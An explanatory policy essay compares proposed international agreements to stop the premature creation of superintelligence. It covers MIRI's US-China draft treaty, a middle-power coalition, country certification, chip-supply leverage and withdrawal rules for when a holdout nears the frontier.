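*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, would initially give the only two seats on its governing council to the United States and China, and both would have to agree before the council could act. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model is among the most advanced. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 leading AI chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level.

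The drafters want the whole world to join eventually. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

An outsider can weaken the agreement without trying to build superintelligence. MIRI warns that a member could secretly move forbidden research to a country without inspectors, and that this risk would damage trust among members. Researchers might also emigrate to a holdout. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, so even a few emigrants could help a holdout a great deal. Companies in non-member countries could undercut members' companies by skipping safety costs, and the companies that lost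 business would lobby their governments not to join. Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and the cost would be highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it.

Better training methods are a slower threat. They have historically cut the calculations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, too few for members to have to report. MIRI expects that a holdout with few chips would need many years to make that much progress.

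The draft's main defence is to deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment for making them. MIRI thinks if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could follow the rules without signing, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

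Members would bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping the banned research anywhere in the world. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for holdouts to hire. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing, and poorer members would get help with their costs. Holdouts would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, wider sanctions.

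If none of this stopped a project, members could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to seizing chips or bombing data centres. Members promise not to retaliate when another member takes a measured protective action, but a holdout has made no such promise. MIRI's *Summary* nevertheless presents the draft as a way to avert war, because it gives governments inspections and a disputes procedure to try first. The drafters also think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

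Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that, even without a treaty, states would attack a rival's data centres to stop it from racing to superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument into separate claims. The threat of attack is most believable against a country with a few large data centres and no nuclear weapons. If the United States or China left the agreement, the other would have to consider bombing a nuclear power.

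Either founder could also block a surprise inspection on its own soil, because the council must approve such inspections unanimously. To compensate, the draft lets each founder gather its own intelligence and see everything the agreement's technical staff collect.

The drafters acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest a gradual path that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and limited disclosures. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would fit its early stages. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on another plan that would start with these two countries, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China within a deal among all major powers. It would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

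### Starting without either superpower

ControlAI and Conjecture wrote their proposal for middle powers, countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil that have influence but can't match the United States or China in AI. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to penalise anyone. ControlAI and Conjecture consider the threshold high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without a superpower joining.

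The population test is harder to pass. The 14 larger OECD countries other than the United States have 844 million people, about a tenth of humanity, according to CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels. The table shows one possible membership that passes both tests, using approximate figures for 2025.

| Member | GDP ($ trillion) | Population (million) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.0 | 450 |
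| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| India | 4.1 | 1,460 |
| Britain | 4.0 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Total | 37.6 | 2,195 |
| Share of world | 32% | 27% |

Without India, this group would have only 9% of the world's people. The European Union and India could also start on their own, with about 21% of world GDP and 23% of world population. India would therefore have some of the bargaining power that Russia had over Kyoto, but not a complete veto, because Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines could together take its place.

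Neither test measures strength in AI. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 computing clusters from Epoch AI's data, puts 77.6% of their power in the United States and 10.8% in China. All other countries share the remaining 11.6%. Some of them, such as the Gulf states, are outside the example, so the six members would probably hold between 5% and 10%. American companies also own much of the computing in Europe. Epoch AI estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 Europe will have about 5%, and all other countries except the United States and China about 11%.

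The coalition's power would therefore have to come from trade. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed lines, all members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Acting together is meant to make the penalties predictable and to spread any retaliation across the members. The designers also hope that as the coalition grows, each superpower will see that it could seriously weaken the other by joining.

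The United States could still choose which members to punish, as it threatened to do over the shipping rule. The proposal's designers have conceded that their first version did not address such pressure, and have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. But those penalties would make governments more reluctant to sign. The designers also say the coalition would need leaders deeply convinced that superintelligence threatens their countries, because US pressure could easily overcome weaker motives. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and argues that any member could gain a lot by defecting.

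Members would also depend on the country they were trying to restrain. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, a US company.

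Brookings expects the US to react even to a much milder middle-power effort that did not try to stop American development. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use its security alliances to discourage participation. Many likely members also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said countries could not combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings recommends that middle powers stockpile chips, diversify their suppliers and keep their software portable. These measures would reduce the harm from a cut-off but would not close the gap in computing power.

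Timing may be an even bigger problem. The designers accept that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may tolerate enormous economic losses to build it first. One reply is that sanctions could still slow its programme while middle powers prepared to deter it militarily. But in earlier work the same designers judged nuclear threats a very unreliable deterrent here, because the red line would be unclear and there would be no smaller response to try first.

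Other researchers suggest different ways for middle powers to use their influence. Forethought suggests that they help the United States and use its need for them in its competition with China as bargaining leverage. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that they could pool their computing power and build competitive frontier models. Either course might serve their national interests better than a confrontation, but neither would slow the race, and the second would add another developer to it.

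### What the chip suppliers could withhold

A middle-power coalition's strongest threat would be to cut off supplies for making AI chips. Four places have suppliers that would be hard to replace.

| | What it supplies | What it would risk by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML's business, which relies on American technology |
| Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips, made by TSMC | Most of TSMC's revenue and US military support |
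| South Korea | Much of the fast memory that AI chips need | Sales that the American company Micron could take over, and US military protection |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and specialised chemicals | Customers who find or build other sources, and US military protection |

Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands, but past negotiations suggest it is hard to use. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China an older type of ASML machine that can still make fairly advanced chips.

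The Dutch government restricted the best of these machines in June 2023, under American pressure, but let ASML keep shipping them for several months. China's share of ASML's sales doubled that year to 29%. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some less advanced machines too, and the Dutch later adopted matching rules. None of the former American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had held them back.

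Dylan concludes that ASML alone gives the Netherlands little leverage. The light source for ASML's best machines comes from San Diego, and the company makes those machines under an American licence. To have real leverage, a middle power must control something the stronger country can't easily replace, lose less than that country from a cut-off, and be able to withstand retaliation.

This was a dispute between allies over sales to a third country, so it may understate what several frightened governments could do together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country growing at that rate could install no new chips for a year, it would end the year with 30% of the computing it would otherwise have had. But it would keep its existing chips, and TSMC's factories in Arizona could still supply the United States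 with some new ones. Taiwan would also be defying the United States, which it relies on for protection against China. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might still try it if they felt desperate enough.

A cut-off also encourages customers to find other suppliers. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other sources and expanded production at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school in Cambridge, calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. But a superpower could weaken the threat of a cut-off without becoming fully self-reliant, by first replacing the parts that unfriendly governments controlled.

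An embargo on both superpowers would also hurt China less than the United States, because China has never been able to buy ASML's best machines and has been developing its own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% measured by electricity use, and expects 15% by 2031. The difference between the two current estimates suggests that China's chips do less work for the same power.

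If Taiwan and its partners withheld chips from both the United States and China, they would slow the American programme more than the Chinese one and might give China the lead. The middle-power proposal partly addresses this objection, because its later penalties would apply to all of China's trade. Under MIRI's design, Chinese chip production would make little difference while inspectors were monitoring the factories, but it would make it easier for China to leave the agreement.

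### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would supervise developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met a common minimum. Certified countries would refuse goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to that country.

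Aviation works in a similar way. From 2021 to 2023, American officials judged that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards, so Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States. This gave the airlines a reason to want a better regulator. Developers in an uncertified country might likewise press their government to meet the AI standard.

To stop members from free-riding on one another's penalties, Trager and colleagues suggest that after a transition period, a country should lose its certificate if it doesn't enforce the import rules. Members would then have to coordinate to stop enforcing the penalties, rather than to impose them. This would work well in a large coalition, but in a small one, a government forced to choose between its certificate and trade with the United States would probably give up the certificate.

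The proposal has no numerical threshold for starting. It suggests that a small group could begin while wider talks continue, partly because this alternative might help the wider talks succeed. Developing countries could join cheaply if the organisation monitored companies for them.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit to set milestones, and to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park was two months after they revised the paper, but governments did not set up such an organisation there or at the summits that followed. The Call for Control revived the idea of an international standards body in September 2026, but did not propose certifying countries or making market access depend on certification.

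The import rule would be very hard to apply to ordinary goods. A German customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car's brakes. Steelmakers that face the EU's carbon charge at least have fuel records, but a company can download a model and use it without leaving a trace in the product. The proposal reduces the problem somewhat, because certified countries would keep uncertified AI out of their own supply chains, so officials could concentrate on goods from uncertified countries. Members could also limit the ban to AI services and software, as MIRI's draft does, but a foreign manufacturer could then use uncertified AI and still export its products to them.

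Which country holds out matters more than the customs procedure. If members excluded the United States, they would lose access to its AI tools, as they would in an AI version of a climate club. If China refused certification, members would have to stop their own companies from using publicly downloadable Chinese models, which are cheap and nearly as good as the best.

The proposal carries less risk of war than the other two, since members would rely on trade restrictions and would not claim a right to attack. But it covers only civilian AI. A government could keep its certificate while its armed forces built a dangerous system, so the organisation would do more against commercial carelessness than against a military race.

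### If a holdout catches up

A treaty also needs rules for what members may do if their measures fail and a holdout approaches the frontier. MIRI's draft gives members little freedom to respond by resuming their own development. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it would face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters suggest members could go further by installing switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. They say they have little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms.

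These rules fit the drafters' belief that one more developer racing towards superintelligence would only add to the danger. They also leave members unable to outpace a holdout, so members would have to stop it, by force if necessary. Few governments would give up the option of outpacing a holdout unless they were convinced that nobody could safely win the race.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing used for training, and that a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap. That country would then need only a data centre, and the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months.

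If a holdout took four months to build a data centre, a member that gave four months' notice on the day construction began could resume work on the day the data centre opened. With 12 months' notice, it would have to wait another eight months. If it discovered the construction two months late, even four months' notice would leave it two months behind. The right notice period therefore depends on how soon members could detect a new project, and better monitoring would allow a longer one.

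A short notice period also makes it easier to leave for other reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 2002 the United States withdrew, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties to the treaty. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

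Even without such a clause, he thinks a non-member on course to overtake the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under treaty law. That defence would be as uncertain as it is for Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban.

Members could also stay in the agreement and relax its limits. Finke proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap on computing. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

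Each possible condition for lifting the limits has weaknesses. Members might wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. They might wait until governments set up a joint global AI project, but if a particular country had to take part, it could keep the limits in place by refusing. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race.

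None of these conditions deals directly with a holdout's progress. Members could add a rule that lets them raise the cap together if an outsider exceeds it, which would keep their inspections in place while they caught up. They would need reliable evidence of what the outsider had built, because developers wanting looser limits would have an incentive to exaggerate the foreign threat.
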